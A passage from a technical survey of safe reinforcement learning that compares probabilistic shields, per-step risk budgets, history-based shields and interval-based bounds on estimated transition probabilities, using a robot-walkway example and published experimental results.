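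The comparison favours ProbShield because it is given the exact safety dynamics, while the other two methods must learn about danger from experience. The results show how much a known safety model helps, but not that ProbShield is the best way to use one.

### A budget for each step

*RECREG* leaves the learner's actions as they are but adds a backup policy, which minimises risk and ignores reward, and gives each step t of the run a risk budget ε_t. The robot takes the learner's proposed action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. When the transition probabilities are known, the designer can compute the safest backup policy and all these risks before training starts. Other versions estimate the probabilities from visit counts or use a learned world model.

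Besides budgets that add up to no more than the risk limit, the main theorem requires a backup policy that meets the limit on its own from every starting state. The risk of the run should then stay within the limit whatever the learner proposes. For runs without a fixed end, *RECREG* suggests the budgets

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}$$

which add up to the limit ε over infinitely many steps.

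The theorem needs a small correction. Its proof looks at the last step at which the learner acts and bounds the risk of all earlier steps by the sum of their budgets. But the backup policy may have acted at some of those steps, and their budgets do not restrict it. Take a limit of 0.051 on the walkway and give the entire budget to the second step. The backup policy moves slowly at the first step. If the robot then reaches cell 2, the fast action has a risk of 0.05 and passes. If it is still in cell 1, only the slow action passes. The total risk is

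$$0.01 + 0.59 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.0331 \approx 0.0527$$

This exceeds 0.051, although both conditions of the theorem hold. Subtracting the backup policy's own risk from the limit before dividing the rest into budgets fixes the problem. The limit then holds because each action by the learner adds less than its budget to the risk of following the backup policy alone. If the backup policy is perfectly safe, the original theorem needs no change.

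### How to divide the budget

Equal shares are the simplest choice but very cautious. If the designer divides 0.07 equally over ten steps, each step gets 0.007. No action on the walkway has a risk that low, so the backup policy makes every decision and the robot crosses slowly. Even with two steps, a budget of 0.035 per step would rule out the fast action in both cells.

Another method starts with the full limit and subtracts the risk of each action as the robot takes it, but this counts the risk in cell 2 twice. Moving fast in cell 1 has a risk of 0.0658, which already includes the 0.0158 risk of crossing cell 2 slowly afterwards. Subtracting 0.0658 would leave 0.0042, too little to allow any action in cell 2.

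*RECREG* therefore subtracts only the immediate chance of a fall and divides the remainder by the chance of survival. After a fast move in cell 1, this leaves (0.07 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.0211, which equals ProbShield's level. The slow action in cell 2 now passes, but the fast one does not.

But these budgets add up to more than the limit, so the theorem no longer applies, and the rule can fail. Suppose the limit is 0.06 and a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. The north corridor has an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The south corridor has a safe route and a shortcut with a risk of 0.05. Nothing can go wrong at the entrance, so the robot keeps its full budget of 0.06 in either corridor. In the south corridor, the rule allows the shortcut. In the north corridor, the rule rejects every option, so the robot follows the backup policy, which has a risk of 0.1. The total risk is 0.5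 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, which exceeds the limit. ProbShield would reserve 0.1 for the north corridor, which leaves 0.02 for the south, so the robot could take the shortcut with a probability of at most 0.4.

The simpler rule nevertheless did well in tests. *RECREG* compares its known-model version with ProbShield on four tasks. "Safety" is the measured share of runs without a violation:

| Task | Required safety | Return with step budgets | Safety with step budgets | Return with ProbShield | Safety with ProbShield |
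|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb, large | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Step budgets gave higher rewards than ProbShield on every task, even though ProbShield can in theory achieve the best possible reward. *RECREG* attributes this to ProbShield's larger action space, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states. Goodall and Belardinelli, who wrote *RECREG*, also helped to develop ProbShield.

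Two measured values fall slightly short of the requirement: 0.951 instead of 0.96 for step budgets on media streaming, and 0.985 instead of 0.99 for ProbShield on the colour-bomb task. Both shortfalls are within the reported margins of error, 0.009 and 0.006 respectively. For ProbShield, sampling error is the natural explanation because the limit provably holds in the model. For step budgets, the shortfall could also come from the weakness in the update rule, and the table doesn't show which caused it.

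### Judging a run by its history

Heck and colleagues decide whether to allow a choice based on the whole run so far, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. A shield observes only one run, so it needs an assumption about what the agent would have done in other runs.

Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible. It adds up the extra risk of each choice compared with the safest one, weighted by the probability of getting that far. If h_k is the run up to step k and d_k the choice made there, the shield allows the latest choice as long as

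$$\sum_k P(h_k)\,\bigl[\beta(s_k, d_k) - \beta(s_k)\bigr] \;\le\; \lambda - \beta(s_0)$$

where λ is the risk limit. On the walkway, the right-hand side is 0.07 − 0.0331 = 0.0369. Moving fast in cell 1 uses 0.0328 of it. Moving fast again in cell 2 would use another 0.95 × 0.0333 = 0.0317, so the shield blocks it.

But the optimistic shield allows a robot to move slowly on its first step and fast from then on. If the robot reaches cell 2 on the first step, the fast action there uses 0.59 × 0.0333 = 0.0197 of the allowance. If it stays in cell 1, moving fast through both cells uses 0.0258. Each history is within the allowance, but the policy as a whole has a risk of 0.0785. The shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices in any single run could have come from such a policy.

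The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in every other run. The highest possible risk on the walkway is 0.0975, so the robot must first act cautiously enough to make up the 0.0275 by which this exceeds the limit. Moving slowly in cell 1 makes up 0.019. If the robot then reaches cell 2, the shield still blocks the fast action, even though a robot that always moves slowly in cell 1 and fast in cell 2 is within the limit. One slow attempt in cell 2 brings the total made up to 0.0308, and if the robot is still there afterwards, it may move fast. This shield guarantees the limit for every agent, but it leaves much of the permitted risk unused.

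No shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every acceptable policy, so the best alternative is a saturated shield, which guarantees the limit and could not allow any other policy without losing that guarantee. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.5 and a deadly route in each of two corridors, a saturated shield might allow the deadly route only in the north, only in the south, or with probability 0.3 in the north and 0.7 in the south. Saturated shields always exist, and there are usually many, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing one.

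### Building a shield from recorded choices

They approach a saturated shield step by step instead. The initial shield allows only the safest actions. A program then goes through a list of recorded histories, each paired with the choice the agent wanted to make next. For each entry, the program adds the choice to the allowed ones and computes the risk of the most dangerous policy the shield now permits. If this risk exceeds the limit, the program removes the choice again.

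On the walkway, the program could add "fast in cell 1 at the start", which permits a risk of 0.0658. It would reject "fast in cell 2 after fast in cell 1", which permits 0.0975. It could then accept "fast in cell 2" after a slow first step. But it would not also let a robot that stayed in cell 1 move fast through both cells, because this would permit the policy with a risk of 0.0785.

The order of the list matters because an early choice of little value may leave too little of the allowed risk for a better one later. This is likely when the learner is still training, because its first proposals are often poor. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield at the beginning to filter the choices.

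The list can come from old log files or from the agent's current runs. In the online version, the shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may allow it from the next run on. The program must not update the shield during a run. With such updates, an agent in the corridor example that always proposes the deadly route could enter the north corridor and get the route approved there, because the shield does not yet allow it in the south. If the agent entered the south corridor instead, it would get the same approval there. It would therefore be certain to fall on its first run, although each version of the shield is safe by itself.

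Heck and colleagues tested their shields on agents with fixed behaviour, in runs of 50 steps. They built the offline shields from a million recorded steps. For the reward-seeking agent and a limit of 0.2, the shields left the following shares of the agent's choices unchanged:

| Task | Risk without a shield | Safest actions only | Online | Offline | Offline, without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
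| Power management | 0.479 | 77% | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.240 | 21% | 54% | 66% | 24% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.912 | 16% | 73% | 74% | 16% |

All the shielded risks were at or below 0.2. The online shield came close to the offline one without needing data in advance. The pessimistic shield was too conservative in these tests, and the optimistic one was no better than the simple threshold rule that compares risks by their difference.

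The last column is for a shield that uses only the current state. It did badly for the reward-seeking drones but slightly better than the full-history shield in power management. It also did better for a random agent in the small drone task, where it allowed 81 per cent of choices. The full-history shield allowed 72 per cent, no more than the shield that allows only the safest actions. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so what the program learns about one run rarely helps in the next.

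The computation is manageable. The online shield answered between 700 and 1,800 queries a second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the shield that allows only the safest actions. It used up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the other shield used at most about 10. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded choices.

### Choosing between the methods

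| Method | Limit on the whole run | Lost reward | What the learner chooses at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbShield | Guaranteed | None in theory | Two actions and a level for every possible next state |
| Fixed step budgets | Guaranteed if they leave room for the backup policy's own risk | Often large | One action |
| Budget updated after each step | Not guaranteed | Usually some | One action |
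| Optimistic shield | Not guaranteed | None from blocking acceptable policies | One action or a mixture |
| Pessimistic shield | Guaranteed | Often large | One action or a mixture |
| Shield built from histories | Guaranteed | Depends on the order of the records | One action or a mixture |

In the walkway example, with the rewards from the linear-programming example, ProbShield can reach 6.80, the best return within the limit. The updated budget allows at most 6.76, because it tests single actions and so never lets the robot hurry occasionally in cell 2. Equal shares over ten steps allow at most 6.36. The gap between 6.80 and 6.76 is much smaller than the differences in the four-task comparison, where the method with the lower theoretical maximum performed better on every task. Ease of training can therefore matter more than being able to use all of the permitted risk.

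ProbShield is a reasonable first choice for a designer who needs a strict guarantee when each action has only a few possible outcomes. In a grid where the robot may slip in any of four directions, the learner must choose up to four levels besides its two actions. Several other moving agents would multiply the number of possible next states, making fixed budgets more attractive. The shields of Heck and colleagues suit an existing agent whose behaviour the designer wants to change as little as possible. Their experiments measured allowed choices rather than reward, and did not test how well an agent learns with such a shield.

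### Updating the learner when its action is replaced

Suppose the learner proposes the fast action in cell 2, the shield substitutes the slow one, and the robot reaches the goal and earns a reward of 1. The Q-learning update could then credit the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one.

One option is to credit the fast action, as if the substitution were part of the environment. Recovery RL, an earlier method with a backup policy, does this. The learner then assigns "fast" a high value although the robot never moved fast, and training does not discourage it from proposing that action again. This does no harm while the shield is correct and always present. But if the shield is still learning and sometimes lets a dangerous action through, the learner may keep proposing that action. *RECREG* cites earlier robotics experiments in which a learner got stuck this way.

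Crediting only the slow action is more accurate, but it leaves the old estimate for the fast action in place. If that estimate is high, the learner will propose the fast action again on every visit. *RECREG* therefore makes two updates. It credits the slow action with the observed result and moves the value of the blocked action towards zero:

$$Q(s,a_{\text{blocked}}) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a_{\text{blocked}})$$

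The proof that this converges to the best policy among the allowed actions requires rewards that are never negative. Otherwise the blocked actions, whose value is zero, may have the highest value in the table. For example, if every step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 0, all allowed actions have negative values, and the learner would choose the blocked ones. The media-streaming task has negative rewards, so the proof does not cover it. If the shield provides the allowed actions in advance, a designer can avoid the problem by excluding blocked actions whenever the learner takes the highest value.

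ProbShield needs no such correction because it uses a fixed rule to convert every network output into an allowed mixture. The learner therefore trains in an ordinary MDP, and outcomes can be credited to its own choice.

When the budget changes during the run, the learner's state must include the remaining budget as well as the cell. On the walkway, the shield allows the fast action in cell 1 at the start, when the budget is 0.07. If a slow attempt then leaves the robot in place, the budget falls to (0.07 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.0606, and the shield blocks the fast action. A table with one entry for "fast in cell 1" would receive a real result in the first case and zero in the second, so the entry's value would depend on how often each case occurred.

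## Bounding the risk when transition probabilities must be estimated

So far, the walkway robot has had a table of its fall probabilities. Suppose it must instead estimate them by counting falls. If the true probability of falling on a fast move is 0.05, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that the robot makes 20 fast moves without falling. The obvious estimate, falls divided by moves, is then 0. A shield that uses this estimate will allow the fast action in both cells, and the robot's real risk will be 0.0975, above the permitted 0.07.

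The 20 moves without a fall support the weaker statement that the fall probability is at most 0.139, with 95 per cent confidence. If the probability were 0.139, a robot would get through 20 moves without a fall only 5 per cent of the time, and less often if it were higher. A shield that uses this upper bound blocks the fast action until the robot has more data.

### From counts to intervals

A designer can turn the counts for a whole model into bounds in three steps:

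1. For each state and action, count the number of tries N and the number k that led to each possible next state.
2. For each transition, choose an error probability τ. The upper end of the interval is the probability at which k or fewer occurrences in N tries would have a chance of τ/2. The lower end is the probability at which k or more would have that chance. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval.
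3. Choose τ so that the errors of all transitions add up to no more than the error the designer accepts for the whole model. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound.

With no falls in 20 moves and τ = 0.05, the second step gives an upper end of 0.168. This is higher than 0.139 because half of the error is allotted to the interval's lower end. The third step raises the upper end to 0.259, because the walkway has ten transitions (two for the fast action and three for the slow one in each cell), so 95 per cent confidence in the whole model requires τ = 0.005.

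The third step increases the number of tries only modestly for large models, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/τ. With a million transitions instead of ten, the robot would need about three times as many fall-free moves to reach the same bound.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which extends the same distance on both sides of the estimate:

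$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

The width of Hoeffding's interval does not depend on how rare the event is, so the interval is loose for rare events such as accidents. If the robot falls 14 times in 1,400 slow moves and τ = 0.005, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0.004 to 0.020, while Hoeffding's runs from 0 to 0.056.

### The worst case over all models that fit the data

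The intervals describe a whole set of MDPs, one for each way of choosing probabilities within them. Such a set is an interval MDP, the most common kind of robust MDP. To bound the risk, the designer assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible while the probabilities are as bad as the data allow:

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions over next states that fit the intervals. The only change from the equation for a known model is the maximum, which is easy to compute for intervals. The program first gives every next state its lowest permitted probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

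Suppose the data contain 1,400 slow moves in each cell, with 14 falls, 560 failures to advance and 826 advances. In the worst case, falling, the most dangerous outcome, has the probability at the upper end of its interval, 0.020. Advancing, the least dangerous, has the probability at the lower end of its interval, 0.552. Staying in the cell has the remaining probability, 0.428. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.020/(1 − 0.428), or 0.035, in cell 2 and 0.069 in cell 1, compared with exact values of 0.017 and 0.033.

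The next table repeats the calculation for different amounts of data, assuming that the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities.

| Tries of each action in each cell | Worst-case risk, slow in both cells | Worst-case risk, fast in cell 1 and slow in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.109 |
| 1,400 | 0.069 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| 70,000 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Exact model | 0.033 | 0.066 |

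After 1,000 tries, no policy provably meets the limit of 0.07, so the designer can't build a shield. About 1,400 tries are enough to let the robot cross slowly, compared with about 23,000 using Hoeffding's intervals. Letting the robot hurry in cell 1 takes roughly 70,000 tries, because the real risk of that policy is only 0.004 below the limit and the uncertainty must be smaller than this gap.

### What the confidence level covers

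A shield built on worst-case risks keeps every policy within the limit if the true transition probabilities lie within the estimated intervals. We can be 95 per cent confident that they do, so the shield's guarantee also holds with 95 per cent confidence.

The 5 per cent chance of a wrong interval differs from the 7 per cent risk of a fall on each run because a wrong interval stays wrong on every run until somebody collects more data, whereas a fall on one run does not affect the next. If a manufacturer copies the shield to a thousand robots, they all share the error. A wrong interval may concern a harmless transition or miss the truth by very little, so it does not necessarily push the risk over the limit, but the risk is no longer guaranteed to stay below it. Over both the data collection and a single run, the probability of a fall is at most 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12.

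### A shield built from samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) combine these intervals with the safety level that their earlier ProbShield carries along in the state. The learner may again mix actions, and the condition on the next levels α(s′) becomes

$$\sum_a v_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\alpha(s') \;\le\; q$$

where v_a is the probability of action a and q the current level. They prove that every policy that meets this condition keeps its risk within the limit for all models in the set. As the intervals shrink, the reward lost to the shield goes to zero, under conditions similar to those for a known model.

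They also changed what the learner chooses. ProbShield's learner picks a level for every possible next state, and *RECREG* attributed its lower rewards to this. The learner now picks only two actions and the proportion in which to mix them. A fixed rule sets the levels by adding the same margin, as large as the condition permits, to the worst-case minimum risk of every next state. If even a margin of zero violates the condition, the shield substitutes a safe mixture computed beforehand.

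The equal margin wastes some of the permitted risk. In the earlier example with known probabilities, a robot in cell 2 with a level of 0.0211 could move slowly, and its level would rise to 0.0276 if it stayed in cell 2, because the goal needs no level. Under the new rule, the goal gets the same margin as cell 2, so the robot's level stays at about 0.0211.

The experiments covered six tasks:

| Task | States in the shield's model | Required probability of a safe run |
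|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited fast downloads | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, no bombs | 225 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, medic soon after a bomb | 4,950 | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 0.95 |
| Pac-Man with slipping | 4,624 | 0.5 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the exact transition probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals. Of the two interval shields, one was given a list of the possible transitions and the other only a minimum probability for each transition. For each task, a simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, and the confidence in the whole model was 0.95.

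The interval shields met the safety requirement, but the point-estimate shield often did not. In Pac-Man, the point-estimate shield still earned more reward, so a designer who looked only at reward would have preferred it. With the largest samples, the interval shields came close to the shield built from the exact model.

The shield without a list of transitions needs more data because it must divide its permitted error among all conceivable transitions, which number 32 instead of 10 for the four-state walkway. It must also establish that it has not missed any transition, which it can do once the lower confidence bounds on the probabilities of the observed transitions add up to more than 1 minus the known minimum probability.

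The experiments are a fairly weak test of small risk limits. Four of the six tasks allow up to half of all runs to be unsafe. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. In the strictest task, a policy with three times the permitted risk would still complete 15 episodes without a violation 63 per cent of the time. The evidence for limits as small as 0.01 therefore comes from the proof rather than the measurements.

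### A shield that learns during training

A simulator that can start in any state is not always available. Brorholt and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the initial state and that the learner must collect its data by acting. The possible transitions are known, but their probabilities are not. The algorithm recomputes its model and shield from the transition counts after every 1,000 episodes, and Q-learning continues between updates.

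They compared three ways of estimating the probabilities:

- MAP, which stands for maximum a posteriori, gives a point estimate. It starts as if the learner had already seen each possible next state nine times, so an untried action has equal chances of all its outcomes.
- PAC, or probably approximately correct, puts a Hoeffding interval around that estimate.
- LUI, or linearly updating intervals, starts with a wide interval and averages each end with the observed frequency. The starting interval counts as much as five to ten observations, depending on how well it agrees with the data.

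The table applies them to the fast action on the walkway, using the settings from the experiments and a starting interval of 0 to 1 for LUI. Each figure is the fall probability that a cautious shield would use.

| Estimator | 20 moves, no falls | 1,000 moves, 50 falls |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.24 | 0.058 |
| PAC | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| LUI | 0.33 | 0.059 |

The experiments used LUI by default because it becomes usable sooner, but the upper end of its interval is not a confidence bound. The interval shrinks as 1/N, while the error of an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N. With a true fall probability of 0.05, the upper end lies below the truth in about 8 per cent of cases after 1,000 moves and in about a third after 10,000. The gap becomes small, so this may not matter much in practice, but the resulting shield has no confidence level. Even the PAC guarantee applies to only one model at a time.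 With ten updates and an error probability of 0.1 for each, the union bound gives no guarantee that all ten models are right.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times on five tasks. The shield accepted an action if the risk over the next 100 steps could still be kept to at most 0.05 after it. The results are for the final policies with the default settings. A model checker computed the failure rates from the true probabilities, so they contain no sampling error from the evaluation.

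| Task | Danger | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Coming too close to another aircraft | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Slipping on the better-paid of two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Being dragged into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the final policy failed in 99.2 per cent of gravity episodes, despite a large penalty for crashing. During training, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations as a shield with the true probabilities in most tasks, even though it started with no transition counts.

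The aircraft figure exceeds 5 per cent because the shield seldom found an action that met its threshold and usually fell back on the actions that looked safest. The other aircraft moves at random, so learning its behaviour takes more data than learning where a fixed obstacle is.

Surprisingly, in the aircraft task, shields that assumed the best case consistent with the data led to safer policies than shields that assumed the worst. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the learner finds a mediocre route early and flies it often, which narrows the intervals along it. The route then looks safe compared with everything else, so the worst-case shield keeps the learner on it. A better route may exist, but its intervals are still wide, and the shield treats rarely tried actions much like ones that have proved dangerous.

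For this reason, the algorithm lets some exploration bypass the shield. On 5 per cent of steps, it picks an action at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. When Brorholt and colleagues confined exploration to the allowed actions, the learner eventually stopped trying new actions once it had an acceptable route, and it missed more promising routes in the antlion and gravity tasks. However, the shield gives no protection on the random steps, about five in an episode of 100 steps.

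Updating the shield more often did not consistently help. In the gravity task, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 and no failures, while updating every 2,000 gave 12.92 and a failure rate of 8.2 per cent. In the antlion task, frequent updates worsened both the reward and the failure rate. Each new shield changes which actions are available, so the learner has to adapt to what is in effect a different task. This is why the rewards in three of the tasks dropped after the first update and then recovered.

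The length of the shield's lookahead also matters. On the crossroads, where both roads take 100 steps, a shield with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let the learner choose the road with a 40.1 per cent chance of failure. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the learner chose the safe road.

### Beliefs instead of intervals

An older design, presented in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), starts from the designer's beliefs before the first step. It describes the unknown transition probabilities of each action by a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_j for each possible next state j. The mean estimate of the probability of moving to j is α_j divided by the sum of all these numbers. When the agent observes a transition to j, it adds 1 to α_j, so the starting numbers act like observations made in advance.

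The agent uses these beliefs in four steps:

1. It calculates the expected risk over the next m steps, using the average probabilities and assuming that it will act as safely as possible after the first action.
2. It approximates the variance of the risk, by working out how much the risk would change with each probability and how uncertain that probability still is.
3. It combines the two into a cautious figure, using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount:

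$$\Phi = \bar\rho + \sqrt{\frac{C}{1-C}\,V}$$

Here ρ̄ is the expected risk, V its variance and C the required confidence.

4. It allows the actions for which Φ is within a set maximum. If there are none, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

A separate Q-learning program learns the task and chooses among the allowed actions.

If the walkway robot starts with α = 1 for both outcomes of the fast action and makes 20 moves without a fall, its expected fall probability is 1/22, or 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.043. For C = 0.95, Φ is 0.23, far above a maximum of 0.07. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, so its bound is very conservative here. The Dirichlet distribution assigns a probability of 78 per cent to a fall risk below 0.07, but Φ drops below 0.07 only when C is 0.24 or less.

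The agent lowers C towards 0 as it revisits a state, so it eventually compares only the expected risk with the maximum and leaves no margin for uncertainty. The mean and variance are also approximations, so C is better understood as a way to adjust the agent's caution than as a guarantee that the risk stays within the maximum.

The main test was a slippery bridge on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent could see two cells ahead and calculated the risk over two steps. It moved in its intended direction with probability 0.96. Mitta and colleagues tried three sets of starting beliefs: one with no information, a weak one that put the chance of moving as intended at 0.75, and an accurate one that put it at 0.96. These are averages over ten agents:

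| Starting belief | Maximum risk | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| None | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

Without prior information, the stricter limit led to more failures per episode. Such an agent estimates that every action near the edge is too risky, so it picks one at random. If nothing bad happens, that action then has the lowest estimated risk, and the agent repeats it on every later visit. One agent kept choosing to stay in a cell near the danger until it slipped away.

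The agent with the weak belief failed far less often than the agent with the accurate one. The weak belief overestimated the chance of slipping in any particular direction, at 6.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so the agent stayed one cell further from the edge. The agent with the accurate belief would walk beside unsafe cells. Its risk limit of 0.01 covered only two steps at a time, and it failed in nearly 3 per cent of episodes. But pessimism can stop an agent from doing its task. When Mitta and colleagues allowed diagonal moves, the agent with the weak belief crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes.

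They also tested the agent in a small Pac-Man maze, with no prior information and a maximum risk of 0.33. Looking three steps ahead, the agent won 207 of its first 275 games and lost the other 68, while ordinary Q-learning lost all 1,500 of its games.

### How many visits a guarantee needs

*RECREG* includes a theorem about how much data its step budgets need when the probabilities come from visit counts. It assumes that danger shows itself within a horizon of H steps. If the designer wants every estimated risk to be within a tolerance ε′ of the truth, the argument goes as follows. Errors in the one-step probabilities can add up over H steps, so each estimated distribution must be within ε′/H of the true one. The number of tries this takes grows with the square of H/ε′ and with the number of possible next states. A union bound over all states and actions adds a logarithm. Each action in each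 state therefore needs a number of visits on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^{2} |S| \,\ln\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is a failure probability.

For 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 20, a tolerance of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 3.6 billion, before any constant factor. The explicit formula in the proof gives a smaller number, 626 million. Over 400 state-action pairs, that is 250 billion steps, which would take a robot that acts 50 times a second about 160 years.

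Most of this comes from the factor (H/ε′)², because each distribution must be accurate to 0.0005. If every action had at most five possible next states, the explicit formula would still require about 99 million visits.

The tolerance must also be smaller than the risk budget of a single step. With 20 equal budgets, a tolerance of 0.01 is useful only if the limit for the whole run is above 0.2. A limit of 0.07 would leave 0.0035 per step, and a tolerance of half that would raise the explicit figure to about 20 billion.

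The theorem adds 2δ to the failure probability for every step, so with δ = 0.05 the guarantee is vacuous after ten steps. A smaller δ fixes this and has little effect on the earlier figure of 626 million, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. An overall failure probability of 0.05 over 100 steps requires δ = 0.00025, which raises that figure to about 669 million.

These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The theorem fixes the amount of data in advance for the worst-case model, whereas intervals computed from actual counts can be narrow where accidents are rare. *RECREG*'s experiments on small models nearly always met the required safety, and the shortfalls were mainly in larger state spaces. But theorems of this kind do not guarantee the robot's safety while it makes the visits needed to collect the data.

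### Collecting the data without breaking the limit

Showing that an action is safe enough requires trying it many times, which the shield is meant to prevent. On the walkway, it would take about 70,000 crossings to establish that the robot may hurry in cell 1, and the robot would fall on about 4,600 of them. The risk on each crossing would have been within the limit of 0.07, but nobody could have proved this beforehand.

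Where a simulator exists, the falls cost nothing, but the confidence level then refers to the simulator's probabilities and not to the real machine's.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds its intervals from data that an existing policy, the baseline, collected earlier. If an action occurs too rarely in some state, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability of choosing it there. This reduces the danger of acting on a few lucky observations, but it relies on the baseline being safe. In tests on four benchmarks, adding the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. However, the data can't bound the risk of an action the baseline never took. If the old robot always crossed slowly, even years of data would leave the fall probability of the fast action anywhere between 0 and 1.

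A known safe policy can pay for experiments with the risk it leaves unused. Suppose the robot has made 2,000 slow moves in each cell, which puts the worst-case risk of a slow crossing at about 0.062. It knows nothing about the fast action, so it has to assume that one fast move in cell 1 is certain to end in a fall. It may then try that move with probability x as long as

$$x \cdot 1 + (1-x) \cdot 0.062 \le 0.07$$

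or on about one crossing in 110. The condition used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues permits such mixtures, although they collect all their data beforehand. As the interval for the fast action shrinks, the robot may try it more often. This stays within the limit throughout, with the chosen confidence, if the intervals are valid at every update. But it is slow, and it doesn't work if the safe policy uses up the whole limit.

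Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that guarantees for exploration usually assume a learner can get from any state to any other, whereas most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They therefore define safety differently, requiring that the agent can get back. A rover exploring Mars, for example, should not drive down a slope that it can't climb back up. Finding the best exploration policy among those guaranteed safe in this sense is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Their algorithm searches a smaller set of safe policies and may miss the best one. In their experiments, which included a Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

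This rule needs no list of forbidden states, but it is not a risk limit. It would let a robot enter a room that is off limits as long as the robot could leave again. On the walkway, the rule would forbid even the step from cell 1 to cell 2, because the robot has no action that takes it back.

A designer with none of these aids has to rely on prior beliefs or accept some accidents at the start. The bridge experiments suggest making the beliefs pessimistic and then checking that the agent can still do its task. Accepting accidents is reasonable if each one does little damage, as when a small robot falls onto a mat. For future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest doing this more deliberately, by starting with an optimistic shield so that the learner collects data widely, then tightening the safety threshold as the estimates improve.

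## Estimating the risk in continuous or very large state spaces

Count-based bounds require the robot to try each action many times in each state. This is easy on the two-cell walkway, because the robot passes through both cells on every successful run. But if the state includes the robot's exact distance from the edge, its heading and its speed, the robot will almost never be in the same state twice, so almost no count will rise above 1.

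The designer can divide each quantity into intervals and treat every combination of intervals as one state. This works for two or three quantities, but a drone needs 12, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. With only ten intervals for each, the model has 10¹² states, as many as the Pac-Man model that was too large to analyse at once. Images contain far more quantities. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers.

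In continuous or very large state spaces, the model is usually a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Similar states tend to behave similarly, so data collected 30 centimetres from an edge also help to predict what happens at 31 centimetres. The predictions are never exactly right, so the designer also needs to know how wrong they can be.

### Wrong predictions and actual falls

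Suppose the function predicts that the robot will be 0.30 metres from the edge after its next step, and that its real position will be within 0.12 metres of the prediction with probability 0.98. This range, called an error band, lies entirely on the walkway, so the robot can fall only if its real position is outside the band. The risk of this step is therefore at most 0.02, and probably much less, because a position outside the band may be on the side away from the edge, or only a centimetre beyond the band. If the prediction were 0.05 metres, the band would extend past the edge. The real position would still be outside the band only 2 per cent of the time, but the risk of a fall could be close to 1.

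The probability that the band fails is thus a different quantity from the risk. Over a run of H steps, they are related by

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; P(\text{band fails at least once}) \;+\; P(\text{robot falls although the band never fails})$$

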